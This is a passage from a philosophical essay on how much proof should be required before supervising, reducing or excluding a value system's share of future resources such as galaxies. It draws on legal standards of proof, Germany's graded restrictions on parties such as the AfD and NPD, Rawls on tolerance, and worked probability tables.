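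The rejected applicant loses one opportunity and can apply elsewhere. He would lose much more if the school announced its reason, because a public finding of misconduct would count against him in every other job application. Stigma makes a mistaken rejection worse without changing the harm from a mistaken appointment, so it raises the threshold. If it made a mistaken rejection ten times as bad, for example, the threshold would be 10/29, or 0.34. Schauer and Zeckhauser also worry that people who see an institution act openly on a small probability may copy it badly and start acting on rumours.

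Taking away something people already have also requires stronger proof. An employer should need stronger evidence to dismiss a teacher than to reject an applicant, because people arrange their lives around what they already have. An employer who keeps a suspect teacher can also dismiss them later, but a dismissed teacher rarely comes back. Years of work without a complaint also make misconduct somewhat less likely, but they don't change how probable it must be to justify dismissal.

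These two considerations conflict when a community excludes a value system early. Withholding distant galaxies before anyone has settled them resembles deciding not to hire someone. But the exclusion and the reason for it would be public, and few findings could carry more stigma than a ruling that a group's aims are too abhorrent for it to receive anything.

Equal probabilities can also feel different. Suppose the 0.06 comes from an applicant's habit of touching students unusually often. If he turns out not to be a harasser, he has probably still behaved badly, so the school will have few regrets about rejecting him. Now suppose the applicant is called Ralph Bizzle, a teacher of that name once went to prison for molesting a child, and 17 teachers share the name. The probability is again about 0.06, but the other 16 have done nothing wrong. Schauer and Zeckhauser think a higher standard may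 be appropriate here. By the same reasoning, a higher standard may be appropriate for restricting a value system whose only suspicious feature is its resemblance to an abhorrent one.

They also see a danger in requiring stronger proof of more important facts. In their example, a university scores candidates out of 100, with up to 5 points for attending meetings and 10 for fulfilling teaching obligations. Suppose candidates lose the meeting points if there is a 0.3 probability that they neglect meetings, but lose the teaching points only at a probability of 0.6. Ten points for 0.6 is the same rate as 5 points for 0.3, so at these minimum levels of proof the two factors have equal weight, although the university meant teaching to count double. A tribunal would make the same mistake if it counted torture far more heavily against a group than fraud but also required far more proof of torture.

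The Vermont case also suggests that employers have more reason than criminal courts to consider complaints together. Suppose 2% of employees are harassers, and a harasser is ten times as likely as anyone else to receive a complaint in a given period. One complaint raises the probability that an employee is a harasser to 17%, but complaints in three separate periods raise it to 95%. Three supervisors who each considered only the latest complaint might all do nothing. Criminal courts have reasons to keep charges apart, since they judge particular acts and want to avoid prejudice, but an employer mainly wants to know how someone is likely to behave. However, the calculation assumes that the complaints are independent, and rivals who stood to gain from a group's exclusion could easily arrange three accusations.

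### Blame requires belief

Ross leaves room for precautions like the school's, but his defence of the criminal standard starts from the idea that blaming someone requires believing they did it. When a babysitter reports that one of two children has drawn on the wall, the parents do not give each child half the blame, because the amount of blame depends on how bad the act was, not on how likely it is that the child did it. Ross adds that a guilty verdict should settle the question for the whole community. He concludes that the evidence must be strong enough for a rational observer to believe the defendant is guilty. A high probability may not be enough, just as someone with a lottery ticket does not regard the draw as settled merely because the ticket will almost certainly lose.

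This requirement sets a minimum, and Ross thinks harsher penalties should raise the standard above it. If one country cuts off a thief's hand and another imposes a fine, he thinks courts in the first should require stronger proof. His explanation comes from a debate about whether practical consequences affect what it is rational to believe. Ross thinks a walker can rationally believe that a mushroom is safe on fairly weak evidence if they only mean to walk past it, but needs stronger evidence even to believe this if they plan to eat it. Intellectualists disagree, because they think only evidence affects whether a belief is rational. On their view, the walker who plans to eat the mushroom may rationally believe on the same evidence that it is safe, but should still check before eating it.

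Ross's minimum does not depend on which view of the mushroom case is right. Even if intellectualism is correct, courts could have moral grounds for requiring stronger proof for harsher penalties. Ross suggests, for instance, that a person's right not to be mistakenly convicted might demand more protection as the punishment gets worse.

Finally, Ross rejects the reverse scale. He thinks the danger of acquitting a guilty person can justify precautions but can never lower the standard for conviction. Suppose someone is accused of sexual wrongdoing and you think the evidence is too weak to blame him. If a friend reminds you how much harm such offenders do when nobody stops them, you have a reason to look at the evidence again, but if it is as weak as you thought, the danger cannot make blame appropriate. You may still keep your distance, and an employer may refuse him a job with children. These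 precautions remain permissible even if a court acquits him, because a verdict of not guilty means only that the evidence fell short.

This asymmetry is the most controversial part of his view. If the danger of eating a mushroom can raise the standard for believing that it is safe, the danger of starving might seem able to lower it. Ross replies that blame is not a tool for producing good results. That is plausible, but prison also serves as a precaution by keeping dangerous people away from possible victims, and the argument about blame does not show why courts should ignore those victims when deciding whether to take that precaution. Ross also acknowledges that precautions can lead to oppression if many people separately take them against anyone who fits an unfavourable profile.

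### Ruling out more remote errors

Gardiner, in *The Reasonable and the Relevant* (2019), doubts that any probability captures what a standard of proof requires. In one of her examples, Sarah wants the Democrats to win the House of Representatives. One website, using surveys taken before the polls opened, gives them a 75% chance. A second also uses exit surveys and early counts, and gives them 65%. Sarah is more pleased by the second forecast. Gardiner thinks this can be rational because the second forecast, despite its lower probability, rests on much more evidence.

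In her account, proving a claim means ruling out ways it could be false. A preponderance of the evidence must rule out the most ordinary ones, clear and convincing evidence must also rule out some more remote ones, and proof beyond reasonable doubt must rule out every reasonable one. Her main example is a woman who says a man agreed to a contract. The most ordinary errors are that she misunderstood him or misremembers the conversation, and a signed document is usually enough to exclude them. She might have forged the signature, but this becomes less credible if his secretary testifies that he planned to sign that morning. The woman and the secretary might be conspiring, but a notary's record of the signing makes that too far-fetched to be a reasonable doubt.

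The same steps apply to the paperclip sect. A recording of suffering minds in its factories might show that the rumour is more than a misunderstanding. To meet a higher standard, the accusers would have to show that nobody faked the recording, perhaps by sending their own inspectors. To meet the highest, they might need inspectors from groups with nothing to gain, to rule out a conspiracy.

Gardiner's account explains why statistics alone seem a poor basis for a verdict. Suppose 100 people watch a rodeo but only 40 paid. Each spectator has a 0.6 probability of being a gatecrasher, but nothing rules out that a particular spectator paid. Similarly, if 95% of groups with certain aims had tortured digital minds, a tribunal could be 95% confident that the next such group would do so too, without any evidence ruling out that it belonged to the harmless 5%. A probability threshold of 0.9 would allow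 the tribunal to exclude the group, but Gardiner's standard would not.

Whether a possibility counts as remote also depends on the society. If police often plant drugs, the possibility that they planted a bag is grounds for reasonable doubt. In a contest over galaxies, rivals would have strong motives to forge evidence, so accusers might have to rule out forgery even at the lowest of the three standards.

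Gardiner does not say whether what the evidence must rule out should vary with the stakes of each case, and her framework works either way. But she suggests that reasonable suspicion and probable cause are different in kind from the standards for verdicts. The police may detain several people for a crime that only one of them can have committed, so the standard for detention cannot require evidence that rules out each suspect's innocence. If supervision resembles a police stop, a probability might be enough to justify it, while exclusion would require evidence that rules out specific doubts.

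Gardiner relies largely on intuition and legal practice to say which errors are remote, so two tribunals could disagree with no calculation to settle it. In *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes*, Fratantonio (2021) sets out three requirements for this sort of account, based on what standards of proof are for, and argues that Gardiner's account and two rivals each fail at least one.

### Is exclusion a punishment?

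Supervision looks like a precaution, because inspectors can watch a group without accusing it of wrongdoing and can leave if they find nothing. Exclusion is harder to classify. A community might exclude a group as a judgment that its aims deserve no share of the future, or as a precaution because nobody could stop it from torturing minds in a distant galaxy.

If exclusion is condemnation, Ross's minimum applies. He does not put a number on it, but suppose it is 0.9. This hardly matters in the original table, where the losses already give a threshold of 0.89. It matters much more if an abhorrent system would do ten times as much harm, because the losses alone then give a threshold of 0.44. At a probability of 0.8, exclusion would have an expected loss of 24, but Ross's minimum would rule it out. The next best option, a reduced share, has an expected loss of 88. If no lighter restriction were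 available, the community would have to leave the system with a full share, at an expected loss of 800.

Treating restrictions as condemnation also creates a problem for the middle tier. If Ross is right about the children and the wall, a community should not partly condemn a group because it is only fairly sure of the group's guilt, although Teichman argues that grading penalties by the strength of the evidence fits both duty-based and consequence-based theories of punishment. The community could still reduce the group's share to limit the damage the group might do, or to condemn a lesser wrong it fully believes the group committed. So the two lighter tiers could keep thresholds that fall as the danger rises, while exclusion would have a fixed minimum threshold.

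If exclusion is a precaution, there is no such minimum, and a system that might do a hundred times the usual harm could lose its whole share at a probability of 0.07. The best argument for accepting this is that it would be hard to explain to tortured minds that their neighbours thought the torture 80% likely but let it continue because they did not quite believe it. Someone who shares Ross's view can reply that the neighbours should have supervised the group or reduced its share. That is a good reply only where lighter restrictions would protect the victims.

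The best argument on the other side is that any tribunal could escape the minimum by calling its decision a precaution. In *Addington*, the Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence even for a precaution, partly because of the lost liberty and the stigma. The loss table can include those harms, but a large enough danger will outweigh them.

Kaplow gives a reason for caution that does not depend on blame. Governments sometimes use courts against their opponents, and they can concentrate resources on a few cases or fabricate evidence. A very strict standard of proof makes this harder. But nobody can reliably identify the political cases in advance, so the same standard has to cover many ordinary cases and will protect some guilty people. Exclusion is unusually open to this abuse because the judges' own value systems may gain from it. A strict minimum standard may therefore be sensible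 even for people who regard exclusion purely as a precaution, though how strict it should be depends on how often tribunals would otherwise abuse the power.

The terms of an exclusion help show which kind it is. A patient leaves quarantine once the danger has passed, and may reasonably ask to be compensated for the lost time. If a community excluded the paperclip sect only because inspectors could not reach its factories, it should offer the sect something it could not misuse, and restore its share once inspections became possible. If the community still kept the galaxies after that, it would be treating the sect as guilty and should have to prove its case to the higher standard.

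## What has to be proved before each restriction?

In 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that the NPD, a neo-Nazi party, wanted to abolish the country's democratic order. The court still refused to ban the party because it was too weak to have a realistic chance of succeeding, so more evidence about its aims would not have changed the result.

A tribunal can make a harsher restriction harder to impose by demanding stronger proof of the same claim or, as the Constitutional Court did, proof of a further claim. The thresholds of 0.125, 0.60 and 0.89 from the loss table all apply to the single claim that a value system is abhorrent. But that claim combines at least three others: that the system's aims are abhorrent, that its holders would act on them, and that they could succeed. A tribunal might also want proof that nothing milder would prevent the harm.

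The choice can determine whether a group is excluded. Suppose a literary club publishes many stories celebrating the torture of digital minds but has never built a digital mind. If exclusion requires only strong proof of abhorrent aims, the stories will eventually provide it. But if the tribunal also needs proof that the club would torture somebody, more stories add little, and it has to find out what the club does with its computers.

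Adding a claim for each harsher restriction also ensures that evidence that justifies exclusion will always justify supervision too, as long as the standard of proof for the combined claims never falls as restrictions get harsher. This is because a group cannot be more likely to have abhorrent aims and act on them than to have them.

### Proving several claims at once

Suppose a tribunal accepts three independent claims, each with a probability of 0.8. The probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Although the tribunal is fairly sure of each claim, it has almost an even chance of being wrong about at least one.

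| Number of independent claims | Joint probability if each is 0.8 | Probability each needs for a joint 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.97 |

In practice the claims will usually depend on one another. If nobody knows how, the probability that three claims are all true, when each has a probability of 0.8, could be anything from 0.4 (if no two are ever false together) to 0.8 (if they are always true or false together). The tribunal can narrow this range by asking how likely each claim is if the ones before it are true. For example, a group might have a 0.8 probability of having abhorrent aims, a 0.9 probability of acting on them if it has them, and a 0.95 probability of succeeding if it acts. The probability that all three claims are true is then the product of these, about 0.68.

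Schauer and Zeckhauser note in a footnote that if every factor in a decision has to meet the same standard as the decision itself, confidence in the decision can fall below that standard. They doubt that anyone could solve this by fixing a higher standard for each factor in advance, because the right figure for one factor depends on how well the others are proved. For example, if three claims have to meet a joint threshold of 0.60, one of them needs a probability of only 0.66 when the other two each have a probability of 0.95, but 0.94 when the other two are each at 0.8. It is simpler to set one threshold for the joint probability of all the claims.

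That still leaves a moral question about people who have abhorrent aims but would never carry them out. A tribunal might think it wrongs them by restricting them, just as it would wrong a benign group. Or it might think that nobody with such aims has any claim to a share. Suppose a group has abhorrent aims with a probability of 0.95 and, if it has them, a 0.5 chance of carrying them out. These are the expected losses, using the original loss table:

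| Would a restriction wrong people who have abhorrent aims but never act? | Full share | Supervision | Reduced share | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, as much as a benign group | 47.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 63 |
| No | 47.5 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 6 |

The tribunal should supervise the group on the first view and exclude it on the second, although the evidence is the same. The disagreement is about who has a right to resources, so a higher or lower standard of proof would not resolve it.

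A tribunal that demanded separate proof that nothing milder would work would partly count that claim twice, because the thresholds from the loss table already compare each restriction with the next lighter one. It should still consider whether the lighter restriction will work as well as the table assumes. At a probability of 0.8, a reduced share is normally best, with an expected loss of 16, against 24 for exclusion. But if the reduced share might fail completely, leaving all 100 units of harm, exclusion becomes the better option once the chance of failure passes 0.11. Requiring the tribunal to be 80% sure that a reduced share would fail would therefore be far too strict, at least on these numbers.

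### How Germany restricts parties

Germany restricts political parties in steps, which makes it the closest real example of a graded scheme. The Nazis had used elections to help destroy a democracy, so Germany's 1949 constitution gave the state powers against parties that oppose the "free democratic basic order". The core of that order is human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

| Step | Who decides | What they must show | How strongly |
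|---|---|---|---|
| Observation as a suspected case | Domestic intelligence agency, with review by administrative courts | The party is working against the basic order | Factual indications |
| Classification as confirmed extremist | The same | The same, and this hostility dominates the whole party | Sufficient certainty |
| Loss of state funding | Constitutional Court | The party systematically works to undermine or abolish the basic order | Conviction of at least six of the eight judges |
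| Ban | Constitutional Court | The same, and the party might succeed | The same majority, but success need only be possible |

Observation resembles supervision, and classification as confirmed extremist is a heavier form of supervision. Loss of funding resembles a reduced share, and a ban is exclusion.

The administrative court in Cologne (VG Köln) sets out both of the agency's tests at length in its order *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026). To observe a party as a suspected case, the agency needs "factual indications", meaning observable facts and more than speculation. It does not have to show that the party breaks the law or behaves aggressively, but the party must be working towards a political result, not merely criticising the constitution.

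The higher administrative court in Münster held that if the agency has such indications, it has a duty to observe the party and can choose only how intensively and by what means (OVG NRW, 2024). Passing a threshold in the loss table also requires a restriction, and does not merely permit one.

VG Köln explained that a confirmed case of extremism differs from a suspected one mainly in requiring more solid facts, and only secondarily in the legal definition of extremism. The agency cannot be absolutely certain because it has to interpret political language and predict what a party would do with power, so "sufficient certainty" may leave some doubt. But the agency must also show that the hostile aims shape the party as a whole, not just a few extreme members.

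Both tests use the same kinds of evidence: party programmes, speeches, training material and the conduct of officials. Lawful statements count because the question is what the party wants to do, and it may reveal this without committing any offence. The Cologne court also held that observation need not meet the standard for a ban, because observation is supposed to be an early warning and a ban can only come at the end of the process.

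Confirmation has consequences beyond extra surveillance. According to DW's *Germany's AfD is labeled far right, populist or extremist* (2026), the state may refuse members of a confirmed extremist party jobs as teachers, police officers or soldiers because it cannot rely on their loyalty to the constitution.

### The AfD in court

The Alternative for Germany (AfD), an anti-immigration party, has challenged almost every step. In January 2019 the agency announced that it was examining the party, a stage before formal observation, and the Cologne court soon ordered the agency to stop saying so in public. The agency later raised the AfD's status to suspected case. The party sued and lost in Cologne in 2022 and in Münster in May 2024, and a further attempt at the Federal Administrative Court failed.

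On 2 May 2025 the agency classified the AfD as confirmed extremist. In a report of more than 1,000 pages covering about three years, it argued that the party defines the German people by descent and regards citizens with roots in Muslim countries as less than equal. The AfD sued three days later, and on 26 February 2026 the Cologne Administrative Court ordered the agency to suspend the classification until the court decides the main case.

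The court agreed with much of what the agency had said and was sufficiently certain that some people within the AfD were working against the basic order. It pointed to the party's 2025 election programme, which demanded bans on building minarets and on headscarves in public institutions. The court considered both demands unconstitutional discrimination against Muslims. The programme's general commitment to religious freedom did not help the party, because it left both demands in place.

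The agency still fell short in two ways. The court strongly suspected that the AfD wanted to give Muslim citizens and citizens with migrant backgrounds a lower legal status, but was not certain of it. The agency could prove that the party made two unconstitutional demands, but it had not shown that these aims dominated the party, and two such demands do not by themselves define a party's character.

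More evidence of the same kind might not have been enough. The agency stressed how many hostile statements it had collected. The court accepted that quantity alone could in principle create certainty, but saw no real change in the kind of evidence since the agency's earlier reports. A thousand speeches attacking Muslims are strong evidence that the speakers dislike Muslims, but much weaker evidence that their party would pass a particular law. The speeches are also not independent of one another.

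The court suspected that the AfD was hiding its real aims for tactical reasons. But the agency had relied on public sources and submitted no secret intelligence about further plans, so the court refused to assume that such plans existed. It treated the suspicion as a reason for the agency to keep watching the party. This is a sensible use of a middle tier, because observation may produce the evidence that the next step requires.

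Surveillance can also spoil the evidence it gathers. An earlier attempt to ban the NPD collapsed in 2003 because the intelligence services had informants in the party's leadership, which made it unclear how much of the party's conduct was its own. The AfD raised the same worry before the court in Cologne and mentioned the agency's fake online accounts, but the court found no sign that such methods had produced a significant part of the evidence. Inspectors who supervise a value system should avoid taking part in its decisions, or a tribunal may later be unable to use anything they report.

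Courts usually examine the facts only briefly in urgent cases, but the Cologne court looked more closely in this one because nobody could undo months of covert surveillance if the AfD later won. *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD* (Shelton and Hallam, 2026) reports that the agency continued to observe the party as a suspected case, the middle of its three levels. The main case was still pending in August 2026, according to DW.

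Later rulings about the party's state branches have gone against it. In June 2026, Bavaria's higher administrative court confirmed that the state's intelligence service may investigate the branch there, according to DPA's *Far-right AfD can be probed in Bavaria over extremism, court rules* (2026). On 29 October, the higher administrative court in Lüneburg provisionally upheld the decision to treat the Lower Saxony branch as an "object of observation of considerable significance", which is a step closer to confirmation. MiGAZIN's *AfD Niedersachsen* (2026) reports that the evidence included terms such as "passport Germans", which a lower court had read as dividing citizens into two classes.

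The rulings from Cologne and Lüneburg do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different organisations and apply different laws, and a view that dominates one branch may not dominate the national party. Five of the 16 branches had a confirmed or comparable classification when the Cologne court ruled, and the court did not think this was enough to characterise the whole party. A tribunal judging value systems would have the same trouble deciding where one value system ends and another begins. If a tenth of a religious movement wants to enslave digital minds, the tribunal may be able to prove the case against that tenth but not against the movement as a whole.

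### Losing funds or being banned

Germany's constitution allows the Constitutional Court to ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order. In 2017, the court found that the NPD wanted to replace democracy with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people and was working towards this systematically. But the court also required concrete and weighty indications that success was at least possible. It did not ban the NPD, which had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament. The court had not required any prospect of success when it banned the Communist Party in 1956.

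The court's president, Andreas Voßkuhle, pointed out when announcing the decision that parliament could amend the constitution to allow lesser measures, such as withdrawing state funding. Parliament did so within months. The new clause covers parties that are "oriented towards" undermining or abolishing the basic order. In January 2024 the court used it to exclude the NPD, by then called Die Heimat (The Homeland), from state funding for six years. The decision was unanimous, according to JURIST's *German Constitutional Court bans state funding for far-right party*. The party had become too small to receive direct payments, but it still had valuable tax breaks.

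The two measures therefore differ in what the government has to prove rather than in the standard of proof. Both require the same two-thirds majority, aims hostile to the basic order, and systematic work towards those aims. For a ban, the government must also show that the party could possibly succeed, which is a much lower standard than the one for its aims. German law thus raises the standard of proof over the first two steps, from suspicion to sufficient certainty, and adds a further claim to prove at the last step.

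This combination makes sense in terms of expected loss. Banning a party that cannot succeed prevents little harm, however bad its aims, and restricts political competition. If the party might succeed, the possible harm is so great that even a modest chance of success can justify a ban. The Constitutional Court argued from principle, holding that a ban is a preventive measure and not a ban on a worldview.

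The requirement also makes timing difficult. The NPD was too weak to ban, but by the time a party is strong enough, millions of voters may support it. CORRECTIV's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, a guide by a German investigative newsroom, explains that only the federal government or either chamber of parliament can apply for a ban. It also records politicians' reluctance during 2026. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the hurdles "very, very high", and Markus Söder, who leads Merz's Bavarian sister party, feared that a case would make martyrs of the AfD. In a May survey, 47% of respondents opposed a ban and 38% supported one. In August, two leading politicians proposed a narrower case against the party's most extreme branches. On 2 December, Märkische Oderzeitung's *Innenministerkonferenz* (2026) reported plans for the federal and state governments to examine a ban together.

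Many of these politicians regard a ban as a last resort. But once a party meets the constitution's requirements for a ban, the Constitutional Court does not consider whether a milder measure would be enough. The politicians who decide whether to apply for a ban make that judgement, and some of them compete with the party for votes.

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view of timing in *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003). Turkey's Constitutional Court had dissolved Refah, an Islamist party that was the largest in parliament and had recently led the government. The European judges unanimously upheld the decision. They asked whether there was plausible evidence that the danger to democracy was sufficiently imminent, whether the party was responsible for its leaders' statements and acts, and whether these together gave a clear picture of an undemocratic society that the party advocated.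 They concluded that a state need not wait until a party has taken power and begun to carry out its plans. Unlike the German court, they also considered whether the ban was proportionate.

Both courts let the state act with weaker proof of a group's danger than of its aims. The same approach would suit the division of distant galaxies, because the harm may be impossible to stop after a group's probes have left. A tribunal that required strong proof that a group would succeed might get it too late. But if it required no proof of danger, it could exclude the literary club.

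### Rawls on the intolerant

John Rawls considered a similar problem in section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he asked whether a just society must tolerate a sect that would suppress other religions if it could. He thought the sect has no right to complain if others restrict it, since it would do the same to them. Even so, he argued, the tolerant should restrict it only when they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and that of the institutions of liberty are in danger.

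Rawls's condition is a sincere and reasonable belief that the sect endangers security and liberty, so proof that it holds intolerant views is not enough. Requiring sincerity excludes people who use danger as a pretext, such as rivals who want the sect's property, and requiring reasonableness means the belief must have good reasons behind it. Rawls sets a stricter standard for limiting liberty of conscience in his previous section, where he says that damage to public order should be reasonably certain or imminent. A possibility of damage, or in some cases even a probability, is not enough, and the evidence must be of a kind that everyone can accept.

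Rawls separates the right to complain from the permission to restrict, and so avoids the second view in the table about people who never act on their aims. Even if a restriction does not wrong the sect, other citizens have reason to preserve equal liberty as a general practice. He also expected the sect's members to gradually come to value freedom as they enjoyed its benefits in a just society, unless the sect began so strong or grew so fast that there was no time for this change.

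A group that owned a galaxy would have no neighbours to soften its views. It might not threaten the liberty of other groups, and the beings most at risk could be the ones it had created. Rawls was thinking of a sect whose members live under the same laws as everyone else, so his condition barely covers victims whom no shared institution protects.

Thomas Mulligan argues in *The Limits of Liberal Tolerance* (2015) that a liberal state should tolerate citizens who choose a strict, hierarchical life, but not other states that force such a life on their people. A value system with its own population is more like a state than a citizen, so the tribunal could ask whether the system's inhabitants can leave, how many ways of life are open to them and what happens to those who change their minds. Mulligan regards these as empirical questions.

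Mulligan also holds that the degree of offence determines the degree of intolerance, and therefore the remedy. Intolerance means taking some measure against the behaviour, which need not end it at once. If a dog jumps on visitors, the owner should train it, not kill it. This supports grading restrictions by how bad the conduct is, but a tribunal would still need a separate rule for how sure it must be that the conduct occurred.

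### Can a tribunal prove that values are abhorrent?

Questions about evidence are easy to confuse with questions about values. Schauer and Zeckhauser give the example of the 1992 American presidential campaign, when newspapers reported allegations about Bill Clinton's sex life. Some people doubted that the allegations were true, and others doubted that they mattered even if true. Because people confused these two doubts, few thought clearly about how sure a newspaper should be before publishing. Similarly, a tribunal could be certain what a group does with its galaxies but unsure whether what it does is abhorrent.

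One approach is to give the moral claim a probability too. The legal scholar Gary Lawson provided a model for this in "Proving the Law" (1992). Lawyers have detailed rules about how strongly a party must prove a fact, but Lawson noticed that they rarely ask how strongly anyone must prove a claim about what the law means. He argued that these claims need standards of proof too, because they can also be uncertain. Some existing rules already work roughly this way. For example, American courts are supposed to read a criminal statute in the defendant's favour if it remains seriously ambiguous, which in effect requires stronger proof from the prosecution for its interpretation.

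Schauer and Zeckhauser cite Lawson when they suggest multiplying the two probabilities. A decision-maker could then accept weaker proof of a fact that plainly matters than of one that might not. Let *f* be the probability that a group behaves as its accusers say, *m* the probability that such behaviour is abhorrent, and *τ* the threshold. The restriction is justified when *f* × *m* is at least *τ*, so *f* must be at least *τ*/*m*:

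| Probability that the behaviour is abhorrent (*m*) | Factual proof needed for supervision | For a reduced share | For exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.75 | Impossible |
| 0.30 | 0.42 | Impossible | Impossible |

For torture, *m* is close to 1 and hardly affects the result. For disputed practices, *m* limits the result however strong the factual evidence is. For example, a community with 30% credence that it is gravely wrong to create the contented digital servants Forethought describes could supervise the makers, but could not reduce the makers' share even with complete records of everything they did. This would protect unpopular minorities from majorities that are sure of the facts but don't examine the moral question carefully enough.

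But that protection depends on how bad the practice would be if it were wrong. If the possible harm is ten times as great, the threshold for a reduced share falls to 0.13, and 30% credence is more than enough. Proponents of a moral view can therefore weaken the protection simply by describing the harm as enormous.

It is also unclear how a tribunal would arrive at *m*. Lawyers who disagree about a statute still agree that its text and earlier rulings count as evidence, but people who disagree about the digital servants may not agree on what counts as evidence. One side might cite the servants' contentment, and the other might regard that contentment as part of the wrong. The tribunal could not rely on the number of people who hold each view, because a million people who learned the same moral view from the same culture do not provide a million independent reasons to believe it, and past majorities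 were confident that many harmless things were wicked. Some philosophers also deny that moral claims are true or false. If they are right, it is hard to say what a probability of 0.30 would measure.

The alternative is to require proof only about a group's conduct and its consequences. Rawls's demand for evidence that everyone can accept suggests this approach, as do Mulligan's questions about leaving and changing one's mind. Inspectors don't have to decide what makes a life good to find out whether a group's inhabitants are free to leave. An accused group would also have a definite charge to answer, such as whether its factories contain minds, even if it had no way to show that its values are good.

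However, somebody still has to decide which conduct justifies a restriction. Mulligan says that a state can remain neutral about the good life and still prevent murder, because violence is not a moral good. He compares himself to someone who has no theory of good art but knows that his own drawing of a robot in a top hat is bad. His argument is convincing for murder, where almost everyone already agrees, but less helpful for the digital servants, who might all choose to stay if they were free to leave.

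The German constitution declares human dignity inviolable, so the agency never has to prove in court that racism is wrong, only that a party's aims are incompatible with equal dignity. Applying this rule still takes some moral judgement. The AfD complained to VG Köln that the agency found a violation of dignity wherever it had moral misgivings, and so made the concept meaningless. The court answered with fairly specific tests, such as whether a policy would give some citizens fewer legal rights because of their religion.

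This seems the best arrangement for value systems too, because it lets people argue about what is abhorrent before they know which groups will face accusations. They could list forbidden uses of resources, such as creating minds in order to make them suffer, and a tribunal would then have to prove only that a group had used its resources in one of those ways or was likely to. Moral uncertainty would affect what goes on the list. A community might require near-unanimity before listing a practice as grounds for exclusion, but allow supervision of practices that a sizeable minority finds gravely wrong. Torture would be grounds for exclusion. The digital servants would probably fall under supervision, and inspectors could then check whether they are as happy as their makers claim.

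## Can light restrictions add up to exclusion without enough proof?

A tribunal that halves a group's share four times leaves it with 6.25% of the original. In the loss table for the four options, a reduced share requires a probability of 0.60 and exclusion requires 0.89. If the case against a group has a probability of 0.65, the group could therefore lose almost all of its share without its accusers offering the proof that exclusion requires.

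### Four halvings

The tribunal goes wrong by judging each cut as if it were the first. Suppose a group, if abhorrent, would do 100 units of harm with its full share and proportionally less with a smaller one. If the group is benign, each halving wrongs it by 75 units. Later halvings take fewer galaxies, but the group minds losing each one more because it has already given up the projects it cares about least.

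| Share left | Added wrong | Harm averted | Threshold for this cut | Expected loss at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | – | – | 65 |
| 50% | 75 | 50 | 0.60 | 59 |
| 25% | 75 | 25 | 0.75 | 69 |
| 12.5% | 75 | 12.5 | 0.86 | 87 |
| 6.25% | 75 | 6.25 | 0.92 | 109 |

At a probability of 0.65, the tribunal should halve the share once and stop. If it keeps halving the share because 0.65 is above the threshold of 0.60, it ends with an expected loss of 109, which is far worse than leaving the group alone.

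Repeated cuts are not always a mistake. For a group like the paperclip sect, whose losses may rise in proportion to resources, evidence that justifies the first halving also justifies exclusion, so repeated halving only delays a justified result. But the tribunal would still be evading the rules if the community had set a higher minimum standard of proof for exclusion on other grounds, such as Ross's view that blame requires belief.

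One remedy is to judge each new restriction by the total restriction it produces. Before halving a group's share for a second time, the tribunal would ask whether the group should be left with 25% of its original share, rather than whether it should lose half of what it has now. This works only if the tribunal also considers lighter total restrictions. At a probability of 0.80, four halvings have an expected loss of 65, compared with 80 for leaving the group its full share, so a tribunal that compared only those two options would take nearly all of the share. Two halvings would have an expected loss of only 50.

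The combined effect of restrictions is harder to judge when they differ in kind or come from different bodies. One tribunal might send inspectors, another might bar the group from a region of space, and a third might take half its galaxies. Each would need to know what the others had done and what the group had at the start. The tribunals would also have to decide whether to count losses they did not cause. A group that lost half its galaxies in a bad trade may suffer as much from the next cut as one that lost them to a tribunal. But if tribunals counted such losses, a group could protect itself from further cuts by giving galaxies to its allies.

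### Counting evidence twice

Judging the total does not help if the probability rises without new evidence. Suppose a group starts with a 0.5 probability of being abhorrent, and a witness gives evidence that is three times as likely if the group is abhorrent as if it is not. The odds rise from 1 to 3, a probability of 0.75, and the tribunal reduces the group's share. The accusers then ask for exclusion. A second tribunal starts from 0.75 and hears the same evidence from the same witness. If it multiplies the odds by three again, they reach 9, a probability of 0.90, which is just enough for exclusion.

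A tribunal may not notice that it is counting the same evidence twice. An inspector's report might summarise the original testimony, a new witness might have heard the story from the old one, or the tribunal might treat an existing restriction as a sign of guilt. If, given what the tribunal already knows, the new testimony is only 1.2 times as likely when the accusation is true as when it is false, the odds that it is true rise from 3:1 to 3.6:1, and the probability from 0.75 to 0.78.

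The tribunal can avoid double counting by returning to the original prior at every hearing and counting each piece of evidence once. It could instead start from the latest probability and consider only new evidence, which gives the same answer if nobody makes a mistake. Returning to the original prior is more work, but it lets the tribunal remove a piece of evidence that turns out to be forged.

### Learning from supervision

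A single decision at the start would avoid both problems, but it would lose the evidence that supervision can produce, as observing political parties does in Germany.

Suppose a group has a 0.5 probability of being abhorrent. During a first period of supervision, an abhorrent group would breach the terms with probability 0.8, and a benign group would breach them by accident with probability 0.05. A breach is 16 times as likely from an abhorrent group, so it raises the probability that the group is abhorrent to 0.94. A clean record multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95, which lowers that probability to 0.17.

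These figures assume that inspectors usually notice what an abhorrent system does. If most such systems can hide, so that inspectors find a breach with a probability of only 0.2, good behaviour tells the tribunal very little:

| Chance that inspectors find a breach by an abhorrent system | Probability after a breach | Probability after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

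The loss table shows how much the evidence is worth. If the tribunal had to make a final decision at 0.5, it would choose supervision, with an expected loss of 20. Suppose instead that it can wait, and that the first period is short enough to ignore the losses during it. With good inspectors, the tribunal can exclude the group after a breach and keep supervising it after a clean record, which lowers the expected loss to about 11. If abhorrent systems can hide, a breach justifies only a reduced share, and the expected loss falls only to about 19.

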